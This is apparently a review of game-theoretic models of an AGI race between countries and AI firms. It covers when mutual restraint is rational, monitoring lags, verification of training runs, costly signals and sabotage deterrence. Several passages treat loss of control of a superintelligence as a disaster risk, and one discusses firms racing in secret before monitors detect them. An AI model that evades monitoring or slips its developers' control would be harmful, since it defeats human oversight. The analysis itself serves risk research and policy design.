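Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for RAND, model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, which puts less effort into reducing risks. They choose at the same time, and exactly one of them will develop AGI. The first to do so gets A and the other gets B. Two countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for misuse, loss of control or war. The payoffs to one country are:

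| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Country keeps to baseline** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Country accelerates** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Whatever its rival does, a country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by accelerating, before subtracting the cost c. If this gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. In a trust dilemma, the critical belief is the gain divided by c.

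Suppose that coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a country that holds back alone has a 20% chance of winning. The gain from accelerating is then 24. If c is 10, both countries accelerate even if they trust each other. If c is 30, a country holds back when it is at least 80% sure that its rival will too. If c is 60, it needs to be only 40% sure.

In this model, both countries face the full danger once either accelerates, even if the cautious one reaches AGI first. A country whose rival is accelerating therefore adds no danger by accelerating too. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two accelerating countries might be more dangerous than one, which would weaken the case for accelerating in response to a rival.

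In another version of the game, the countries choose again in every round until one of them develops AGI. Restraint can then last even in a prisoner's dilemma if each country threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does. If accelerating and holding back are equally profitable until AGI arrives, the threat works when c is larger than the gain multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. With a gain of 24 and a c of 10, that chance must be below about 42%. The defector gets a head start of only one round, provided its rival notices the defection within that round.

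Profits earned before AGI arrives can have the opposite effect. Suppose that c is 30, each country sticks to one pace throughout, and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round. The countries will then earn ordinary returns for an average of nine rounds before it arrives. If accelerating alone earns just 0.7 more per round than mutual restraint, it becomes the better choice, and the trust dilemma turns into a prisoner's dilemma.

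Abraham and colleagues conclude that the United States and China could cooperate if both decided that the risks outweighed the advantage of being first. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an example of rivals restraining themselves for this reason, but the Soviet Union violated it from the start.

### The case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind the case for racing: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, a nation's security depends on who that is, and some other country is racing or soon will be. The forum essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes two people who hold such views, which it then argues against. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that governments that understood AI well enough to fear it would also realise that a few months' delay could leave them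 permanently behind. In RAND's terms, growing awareness of AI would raise the value of winning as well as c, so it might not favour restraint.

The other, Hunter Ash, argues that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent here. A country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, and can fire back if attacked. But a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task, might act as soon as it exists. A country that had held back from building one would then have nothing to retaliate with.

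AGI could also cure diseases and speed up economic growth, and delaying it would delay these benefits. Safety researchers may need more capable systems, both to study and to help with their work. If the benefits are large enough and the dangers small, both countries would prefer racing over mutual restraint, and the game would be a deadlock.

Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, disagree about whether speed itself is dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which states can't tell how far their rivals have got, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety, and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. Kreps's argument depends on openness, which is hard to expect from rivals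 who each hope to reach AGI first.

### Dangers that the winner would share

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that this advantage makes racing dangerous, even for the country in the lead.

One danger is war, because a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent might first launch a limited strike on the leader's data centres and chip factories, hoping the war would stay limited too. If it could steal the research instead, it would have less reason to attack, but the leader would lose its lead. The leader could avoid both outcomes if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence meant, but then it would have no reason to race them. It could try to work in secret, but that would be very hard for such a large project. Its rivals might also hold off because they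 thought they could still win, but that implies a close race with no time to spare for safety.

The leader might also lose control of what it built. A system that could defeat every army and every other AI would probably have improved extremely fast, leaving little time to learn how to control it. Even if the leader kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so an American victory could end the democracy that Americans had raced to protect.

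Katzke and Futerman give mutual restraint a payoff of 10, defecting alone 2, mutual defection 1 and holding back alone 0. (Their printed table swaps the payoffs for defecting alone and holding back alone, but their argument requires the order given here.) The critical belief is one ninth, so a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, even if it thinks the rival will probably defect. They conclude that methods for checking compliance could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

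Another example in their paper requires much more trust. The United States is on the verge of building superintelligence and believes that doing so has a 10% chance of destroying humanity. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as extinction. The United States therefore builds. It would hold back only if it thought China's chance of building was below 10%, so its critical belief is 90%. A state that cares only about survival can thus have a very low or a very high critical belief. It is high in this example because wrongly trusting a rival is as bad as extinction, while racing has a 90% chance of being safe.

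Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the payoffs that supporters of racing assume, and change them one at a time:

| Change | Racing alone | Mutual restraint | Mutual racing | Holding back alone | Critical belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (the case for racing) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | none |
| A race is more dangerous | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | none |
| Winning is less decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
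| Cooperation and deterrence reduce the risks | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 33% |

They base the first change partly on the variety of possible disasters. Making AI systems do what their designers intend would not prevent someone from misusing them, a rival from starting a war to stop them, or societies from gradually handing over power to them. Faster development also leaves less time for safety research. At twice the speed, researchers would have half as long to work with systems at each level of capability.

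After the first two changes, racing is still never worse than holding back. Only the third creates a trust dilemma, and it assumes that countries can cooperate or deter each other well enough to reduce the risks. The tables therefore don't show that danger alone makes restraint rational. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum may have been too cautious. They lower the payoff for racing because of the danger only when both sides race, although a lone racer could also lose control of its AI.

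### How likely a disaster has to be

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also applies the risk of losing control to a side that races alone. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. If both build it, each is equally likely to win, and losing is as bad as winning is good. Whoever wins may lose control of it, a disaster for both sides. In the table, winning is worth 10, losing −10 and disaster −90, and only the perceived chance of disaster changes.

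| Perceived chance of disaster | Both hold back | Building alone | Both build | Holding back alone | Game | Critical belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0 | 5 | −4.5 | −14 | prisoner's dilemma | none |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | −9 | −18 | borderline | 100% |
| 15% | 0 | −5 | −13.5 | −22 | trust dilemma | 63% |
| 20% | 0 | −10 | −18 | −26 | trust dilemma | 44% |
| 50% | 0 | −40 | −45 | −50 | trust dilemma | 11% |

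The game changes at 10% because disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. If the two were equal, it would change at 50%. In this model, the threshold would be above 50% only for a government that minded disaster less than it valued winning. Ash thinks deterrence can't work unless the chance of disaster is well above 50%, which would be true only for such a government.

The harm from losing doesn't affect the dividing line, so fear of domination can't turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. But greater harm from losing does raise the critical belief. If losing were as bad as disaster (−90), a government that saw a 20% chance of disaster would need to be 80% sure that its rival would stop, instead of 44%. Ash's worry is therefore a good reason to demand more assurance, but not to race against a rival that is certain to stop.

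Expert opinion does not settle which game developers and governments are playing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. In the example above, roughly half of AI researchers would see a prisoner's dilemma and half a trust dilemma.

### How decisive winning would be

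Developers and governments have less reason to race if the winner gains less over its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would let its holder dominate others. A thirtieth-generation AI might overwhelm a fifteenth-generation one but not a twenty-ninth-generation one. A large lead would also be hard to keep, because rivals could steal the leader's models, train their own on its outputs or sabotage its data centres.

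James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI would not free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. Nobody could rehearse a perfect first strike or missile defence under real conditions, and the other side could use decoys or find new ways to deliver its weapons. Even a country with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear power. Karl Mueller adds that leaders' beliefs may matter more than the facts, so a state might attack a rival's project to prevent an advantage that the project would never have produced.

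If winning the AI race would not be decisive, the case for racing is weaker, but so is the argument that racing could provoke a war. A well-informed rival would have little reason to start a war to stop superintelligence if it could not defeat a nuclear power. Critics who doubt that winning would be decisive therefore can't also assume the highest estimate of the danger, though they could still worry about losing control of AI or about wars that start from mistaken beliefs.

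### When one country is ahead

The two countries in RAND's model are equally capable, whereas Roussel and colleagues let one have a lead. Their model also varies the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control (measured as a multiple of the value of a safe victory), and uncertainty about the technology. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control. A country that pauses develops AI more slowly but can still win, and if it does, it has no risk of losing control. Their "moratorium" is therefore closer to slow, careful development than to a ban.

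Only the winner's choice affects the danger in this model, so a country that holds back can reduce the danger even if its rival races. If losing control is bad enough, a country will pause regardless of what its rival does. The table shows how bad it must be for each outcome, using the model's formulas and assuming that the winner takes everything and technological uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1).

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Both race | Trust dilemma | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
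| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | – | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | – | above 4.3 |
| 88% | below 1.4 | – | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

Expectations are decisive only in the trust dilemma, which covers the widest range of conditions when the two countries are evenly matched. The trust dilemma disappears once the leader would win about four times in five. A laggard that isn't too afraid of disaster then races whatever it expects its rival to do, because cutting safety is its best chance of catching up. Roussel and colleagues' formulas show that a modest gap makes a race harder to avoid, although they describe the temptation to race as strongest when the countries are evenly matched.

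If second place is worth 30% of first place instead of nothing, two evenly matched countries face a trust dilemma once losing control is about 0.8 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Doubling technological uncertainty has nearly the same effect.

Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up, and President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. Most of this evidence comes from Western countries, and public concern doesn't show how much a government would give up. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Leonard Dung co-wrote both this paper and *Against racing to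 AGI*, so the two are not fully independent.

### Whether rivals see the same danger

Each of these models assumes that both sides agree on how great the danger is. If, with the payoffs used earlier, A puts the chance of disaster at 20% and B puts it at 5%, A is in a trust dilemma but B is in a prisoner's dilemma. B therefore builds regardless of what A does, and A builds too because it expects B to.

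Uncertainty about a rival's fears has a similar effect. Suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that B sees the same danger, and that B will build if it doesn't. For A to hold back, it must be 89% sure that B would hold back if B did see the danger.

There is little public evidence about what the decision-makers believe. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said only that it isn't zero. In a speech, China's president, Xi Jinping, mentioned the risk of losing control of AI. Such remarks don't commit the speakers to anything, so they are weak evidence of what the speakers believe.

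Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that when one country races, its rival may decide that it has to race to avoid domination, or wrongly conclude that mutual restraint is impossible. They are more confident that racing changes how rivals see their incentives than that it changes the incentives themselves. To show that no race was under way in 2025, they point out that governments were investing little in the most advanced AI, researchers were moving freely between countries and many leading models were open for anyone to download. This is good evidence that governments were not yet racing at full speed, but weaker evidence that they would hold back once they thought superintelligence was close, because a government that doesn't believe in superintelligence has no reason to race for it.

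### Why companies may race when governments would not

Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct the companies in their countries. Companies that decide for themselves have different payoffs, because they earn money from each new model long before AGI arrives. Such a company may hurry whether or not it expects its rivals to.

A company also bears only part of the harm it may cause. In the payoff table, a government counts a disaster as −90. Suppose a company counts it as −30, because it can't lose more than it is worth and ignores the damage to everyone else. The chance of disaster at which a prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma then rises from 10% to 25%. If the company and its government both put the chance of disaster at 20%, the government is in a trust dilemma with its foreign rival, but the company is in a prisoner's dilemma with its competitors. Reassurance that others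 will hold back might be enough to make the government do the same, but it would not be enough for the company.

Human extinction is an exception, because it would kill the company's owners and managers too. But many lesser disasters, such as an attack with a pathogen designed by AI, would mostly harm people who had no stake in the company. Executives who fear extinction may also want to hold back when their investors don't.

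Governments don't always act on their country's long-term interests either. Roussel and colleagues point out that a party facing an election may choose policies that conflict with those interests, and it may gain more from quick economic growth than from avoiding a disaster years away. But a government can change the payoffs of the companies under its control, for instance by making them pay for harm they cause or fining any that skip safety tests. That could end a prisoner's dilemma between two American companies without either having to trust the other, but no authority can do the same for the United States and China.

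## Conditions under which mutual restraint survives suspicion

Where no authority can punish defection, rivals can still punish each other by ending their own restraint. This threat deters a party that cares enough about the future and expects its rival to detect a defection soon. Rivals that distrust each other's motives can therefore hold back if each can see what the other does.

### Repeated play and slow detection

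In the yearly prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each party saw a defection within a year and then defected for good. Discovery may take longer. The monitoring lag, L, is the number of rounds before it happens. The weight on the future, d, is how much a party values a point next year compared with a point now. It is lower if the party is impatient or the contest may soon end. A party that defects gets T for L rounds and P in every later round, instead of R throughout. Defecting brings no gain if

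dᴸ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the same payoffs as before (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0), the right side is 0.5. The last column of the table shows how sure each party must be, when d is 0.8, that its rival is holding back conditionally and is not a committed racer.

| Rounds before discovery | Lowest d that sustains restraint | Critical belief if d is 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 14% |
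| 2 | 0.71 | 39% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 91% |
| 4 | 0.84 | none |

When detection lags by three rounds, the threat is still strong enough to sustain restraint, but only between parties that hardly doubt each other. As detection slows, suspicion becomes more damaging well before restraint becomes impossible.

Unpredictable inspections work slightly better than a fixed delay of the same average length, because a cheater can't count on a set number of safe years. If cheating has a 25% chance of being discovered each year, it lasts four years on average, but restraint requires a d of only 0.80, compared with 0.84 when discovery always takes four years.

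Inspectors can also make mistakes. Suppose d is 0.8 and inspectors wrongly report a defection in 5% of years. Mutual restraint would be worth 15 points without errors, but it is worth 13.3 if any report ends it for good. If the parties instead defect for two years after a report and then resume restraint, it is worth 14.3, and neither gains by cheating. A single year of punishment would be too short to deter cheating.

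More parties mean more false alarms. If inspectors wrongly accuse each party in 5% of years, two parties have a 90% chance of getting through a year without a false accusation, but ten have only a 60% chance.

### Racing and pacing between two firms

In an arms race, weapons and knowledge accumulate, so this year's choices change the situation rivals face next year. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two AI firms. Each firm chooses a speed of development between 0, a pause, and 1, full speed, and can change it at any time. A safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research can currently handle. It rises at a constant speed g, which is less than 1 and outside the firms' control.

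If the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster may happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The rate at which this happens, called the hazard, may increase with the distance above the threshold. Pausing above the threshold doesn't remove the danger until safety research catches up. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Firms discount future profits at rate r.

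Firms that race always develop at full speed, while firms that pace stay level with the safety threshold once they reach it together. To compare the two, Fudenberg and Koh calculate an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing forever from the threshold the same value as it has under the actual, changing hazard. The last column uses α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = ½.

| Effective hazard | Which is an equilibrium? | In the example |
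| --- | --- | --- |
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | racing only | below 0.5 |
| Between the two cutoffs | racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | pacing only | above 1 |

Each cutoff is the extra profit growth that a firm weighs against the danger. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.5. If a rival will race anyway, its progress hurts the firm whatever the firm does, so racing adds the full (1 − g)α, or 1. The cutoffs differ by (1 − g)β, so expectations matter over a wider range when each firm's progress takes more profit from the other.

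Fudenberg and Koh work through an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, where racing and pacing (slowing to the speed of safety research) are both equilibria. For two tied firms at the threshold, pacing forever is worth 0.40 per unit of current profit and racing forever is worth 0.3448. If one firm is at the threshold and leads by 0.1 units of capability, it can race, keep its lead and get 0.3448. If it paces instead, its rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. The leader then gets about 0.37 in total if the rival starts pacing too. If the rival is a committed racer, the leader has to resume racing without its lead and gets 0.3396.

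The leader gains about 0.025 by slowing for a rival that reciprocates and loses about 0.005 by slowing for one that doesn't. It should therefore slow down if it thinks the chance of reciprocation is at least 17%. A leader that is wrongly certain its rival is committed to racing will race, and the rival, which would have reciprocated once it caught up, will keep racing behind it. The leader's belief then passes the four-part test.

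Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If the hazard is 0.9 everywhere above the threshold, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the upper cutoff to 0.8, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. A government could in theory end such a race by funding safety research, without changing either firm's beliefs about the other. But making AI less dangerous at a given distance above the threshold lowers the hazard, which favours racing. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds a similar effect in a model of two states. A safety improvement can raise the total risk by encouraging states to deploy more dangerous versions of a technology, but once the technology is safe enough, further improvements always reduce the risk.

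Pacing also depends on where the firms start. If their capabilities are already far above the threshold, waiting for safety research isn't worth it to them, and both keep racing. The model assumes that both firms know where the threshold is and agree on the hazard, which real companies don't. On the other hand, the firms in the model care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to everyone else.

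### How long a firm can race in secret

Companies use new models internally before they release them. In an extension of the model, a firm sees its rival's progress only after a lag of L. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds up a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds by racing too. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, secret racing is worth

(1 − e^(−2.4L)) / 2.4 + e^(−2.4L) / 2.9.

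The first term is the profit from the period before discovery and the second is the profit after it. Pacing is worth 0.40, so it survives if L is at most 0.61. The same calculation for other constant hazards gives these limits:

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag that pacing tolerates | Lead built up during that lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
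| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 1 or more | any | – |

One unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability, so these figures don't translate into months. But they show that firms that see less danger need much faster monitoring, and that no monitoring is fast enough below a hazard of 0.5.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that "embedded evaluators", outsiders who track a company's unreleased models, could shorten the lag. They give the evaluation organisation METR as an example. But mutual racing remains an equilibrium whatever the lag, so evaluators can make pacing possible but can't ensure that firms choose it.

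### Trust that the rival can stop

The firms in that model know each other's motives. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), lets each firm suspect that the other is a committed racer. It also changes two other assumptions. A firm that stops developing can never restart, and the danger comes only from developing new technology, so it ends when both firms have stopped.

If neither firm could be a committed racer and each saw immediately when the other stopped, both would stop by a definite point in every equilibrium. Each firm could stop at that point knowing that its rival would see this and prefer to stop too. When news of a stop arrives after a random delay, the firm that stops first may fall behind while the danger continues. In an example with r = 0.1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and a hazard of 1, racing forever becomes an equilibrium once the average delay exceeds 15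 units of time.

Trust in this model is the probability that the rival is not a committed racer. In the example, stopping together is worth 10 per unit of current profit, racing forever 1.18, and stopping alone beside a committed racer 0.74. Because stopping together is worth so much more, restraint needs little trust. With an average delay of 2, the results are:

| Trust in the rival | What can happen |
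| --- | --- |
| Below 8.7% | Both firms race forever in every equilibrium. |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | Firms that aren't committed racers may all stop at once or never stop. |
| Above 17.4% | Stopping first can pay, and two such firms are unlikely to race forever if trust is well above this level. |

At 50% trust, for example, the chance that two firms that aren't committed racers both race forever is at most about 4%.

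As detection gets faster, restraint can become harder before it becomes easier. Suppose trust is 8.3%. If the average detection delay is longer than about 2.3, the firms can agree to stop on the same day. If it is between about 2.3 and 0.56, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. If it is shorter than about 0.56, a firm gains by stopping first.

Faster detection can make a joint stop harder, because a firm gains more by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. If the rival does stop, waiting is worth 4.1 with an average detection delay of 4, 5.5 with a delay of 2 and 7.9 with a delay of 0.56. As the delay shrinks, a firm therefore needs more trust to stop without proof, but if both firms wait, neither stops. A firm can stop first and expect a quick enough response only when detection is faster still. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where firms can restart and don't suspect each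 other of being committed racers, shorter lags never make pacing harder. Letting firms reverse a pause would probably reduce the problem, because a firm could stop first and still be able to respond if its rival didn't.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger that persists after development stops. Stopping then only keeps the hazard from rising further, so a firm stops when the growth in profit from developing is at most the growth of the hazard divided by the sum of r and the hazard. Suppose r is 0.1, the hazard grows by 0.05 per unit of time, and developing raises profit at a rate of 0.2. A firm facing a hazard of 0.1 stops, because 0.05 / 0.2 is 0.25, which is more than 0.2. A firm facing a hazard of 0.4 has less of a future to protect, and it continues because 0.05 / 0.5 is only 0.1.

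### When knowing a rival's strength adds to the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) identifies another way that information can increase risk. In its model, any number of teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level. A high µ means that skill matters more than taking risks.

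The table gives the probability of disaster when each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

| Teams | µ | Teams know no one's capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that learns it is weak cuts safety because it has little other chance of winning, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, can't react in either way. When teams mind each other's success less, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own, but knowing neither is still safest.

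The teams choose only once, so they can't use what they learn to punish a defector. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) point out that threats of punishment in a continuing contest require some information about rivals. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. The safest arrangement may be to reveal whether a rival is keeping to an agreement without revealing exactly how strong it is, but that is hard if the agreement limits capability itself, as pacing does.

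A close race is sometimes safer than a lopsided one. Stafford and colleagues find that if two states are very hostile and the laggard is capable, the laggard cuts corners while it is behind, so catching up reduces the danger. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, catching up increases the danger.

### Signals that an aggressor would not copy

Monitoring shows what a rival is doing, but a party may also need to know the rival's intentions. Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) explains how a rival can reveal them through a costly signal, an action that a peaceful party would risk but an aggressor would not. Kydd used such signals to explain how Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions, such as his 1988 promise to cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops, persuaded Western governments that the Soviet Union had changed.

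An example shows how such a signal works. A peaceful state gets 4 if both states hold back, 3 if it defects alone, 2 if both defect and 0 if it holds back alone. A greedy state gets 5 instead of 3 for defecting alone. Each of two states thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is greedy. In a single round, a peaceful state defects, because it needs at least a two-thirds chance that the other is peaceful to hold back. Suppose instead that the states split the stakes into two rounds, with 60% in the first and 40% in the second, and that each will hold back in the second only if both did in the first.

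In the first step, a peaceful state averages 2.4 over both steps by holding back and 2.3 by defecting, so it holds back. A greedy state averages 2.6 by holding back to exploit its rival later and 2.9 by defecting at once, so it defects and reveals that it is greedy. If only 20% of the stakes were in the first step, a greedy state would gain by pretending to be peaceful, while if 90% were, a peaceful state would not risk holding back.

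Small reciprocal steps, like those of 1963, have the same limitation, because an aggressor may willingly copy any step small enough to be safe. A series of steps can avoid this if each is larger than the last, since an aggressor has to give up more each time to keep appearing peaceful. The most informative concessions require an aggressor to give up more than a peaceful party would. For example, an AI company that lets evaluators examine its unreleased models gives up little unless it plans to race in secret.

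### Verifying AI development

An agreement to limit AI would need a way to detect large secret training runs. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that specialised chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the training, and inspectors would check that the training described could have produced those fingerprints. Governments would also track the chips, so nobody could train a model on hidden ones.

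*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent verification methods. One uses security features built into chips, two use monitoring devices attached to chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The paper warns that much of the technology has not yet been built or thoroughly tested.

Several imperfect detection methods can be enough if they fail independently. If each of the six had a 30% chance of detecting a secret project in a given year, together they would have an 88% chance. Using all six instead of one lowers the d needed for restraint in the repeated game above from 0.77 to 0.53. If the same trick defeated all six, the extra methods would add nothing.

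*The Manhattan Trap* is optimistic about verification because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and would be separate from the rest of the economy, and verification has worked under these conditions before. This argument is stronger for a secret government project than for companies that train their most advanced models on the same kinds of chips they use to serve customers. Better training methods could also reduce the number of chips a secret project needs.

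Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring thorough enough to reassure one side may leave the other vulnerable. Inspectors of an AI project, for example, might learn how to copy its methods or where best to attack its data centres. An agreement that both sides would keep may therefore fail because neither will accept the inspections needed to prove compliance.

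Outside scrutiny of companies is further along than inspections between states. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, is a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. Such assessments could help companies trust one another, but a foreign government would also have to trust the evaluator.

### Sharing knowledge with a laggard

A leader can also give its rival a reason not to race. In a preliminary paper, Stafford and Trager model two states that make discoveries at random times. One of these discoveries may produce a transformative AI, which benefits the state that gets it first and harms the other. Research also risks accidents that hurt both. Under their proposed bargain, the laggard stops its research, and the leader shares one older discovery for every new one it makes. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

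If the leader shares its technology and the laggard stops racing, the laggard gets new technology without paying for research, and the leader is sure of winning. Both also face fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both sides prefer this deal only when the laggard is two discoveries behind. A laggard that is one discovery behind would rather race because it might win, and a leader that is three or more ahead no longer fears the laggard enough to share. If losing the race is only a quarter as bad, they don't make the deal at any gap, because even a leader with a narrow lead has too little to fear.

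Paying the laggard to stay out of the race avoids giving away technology, but the gap grows until the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this may race while it still can. Sharing technology keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can always return to the race if the leader stops cooperating. In other cases, payment works and sharing doesn't. Stafford and Trager also find that sharing can sometimes last even if the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing research, or if the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered.

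Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons gave up the right to acquire them in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them. Security guarantees from allies also contributed to this restraint. However, some studies they cite find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. This risk could be greater with AI, where a method that improves a harmless product may also improve a dangerous one.

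### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose a harsher way to discourage racing. They expect that if one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and then, if necessary, with physical attacks on data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

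In theory, sabotage can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. Suppose the payoffs are the 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, and successful sabotage of a lone racer leaves both sides with the mutual-defection payoff of 1. If sabotage works 75% of the time, the expected payoff for racing alone falls from 5 to 2, and the expected payoff for holding back alone rises from 0 to 0.75. A party then holds back if it is at least 20% sure that its rival will too.

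The threat of sabotage also has to be believable. If each attempt carried a 10% chance of a war worth −10 to the saboteur, a state would do better to let its rival win. In this example, sabotage is worthwhile only if that chance is below about 7%. A state that thought losing the race would be as bad as losing a war would accept a much higher risk.

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) criticises the proposal to deter superintelligence projects by threatening sabotage, because governments may not be able to tell how close a rival is and so might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Sabotage has to happen before the project succeeds, whereas nuclear retaliation can follow an attack that everyone has seen. The threat of sabotage also gives developers a reason to hide their work and protect their data centres, which would make monitoring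 slower. Parties can resume cooperation if a false report breaks an agreement, but a false report that leads to an attack could start a war.

### From two parties to many

Fudenberg and Koh's results on racing, pacing and trust concern two firms, though they note that their argument about when firms must stop under perfect monitoring extends to more. The models by Stafford and colleagues and the examples of costly signals and sabotage above also have only two parties. Armstrong and colleagues allow any number of teams, and the condition for restraint in a repeated game applies to each member of a larger group.

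A third firm could overturn the two-firm results on pacing because the danger depends only on the most capable firm's position. If the third firm is ahead and races regardless of what the other two do, they would lose profit by slowing down without making anyone safer. They would therefore race too, even if the hazard were high enough that they would pace without the third firm.

A committed racer that starts behind is less of a problem at first. Two leaders moving along the safety threshold can let it develop at full speed without added danger until it catches up. If g is ½, a third firm that starts 0.3 units behind takes 0.6 units of time to reach them. The leaders have that long to persuade it to join them or to get a government to force it to.

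## How expectations about rivals have shaped AI development

OpenAI started out behind its rivals. On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Elon Musk in an email that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails that came out in their court case. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* includes a longer excerpt, in which Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers, pay them as a start-up would, and give the technology to the world through a nonprofit.

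Altman's email is better evidence of motive than most public statements about rivals, because he wrote it in private, before OpenAI had investors or anything to sell. But he was also trying to win over a rich backer who already worried about Google, so he may have picked the argument most likely to persuade him.

His expectation was mostly a correct forecast. In 2014 Google had bought DeepMind, a London company whose founders wanted to build general AI, and there is no sign that it would have stopped that work if OpenAI had never existed. The first fact in the four-part test holds and the second probably does, but the third does not.

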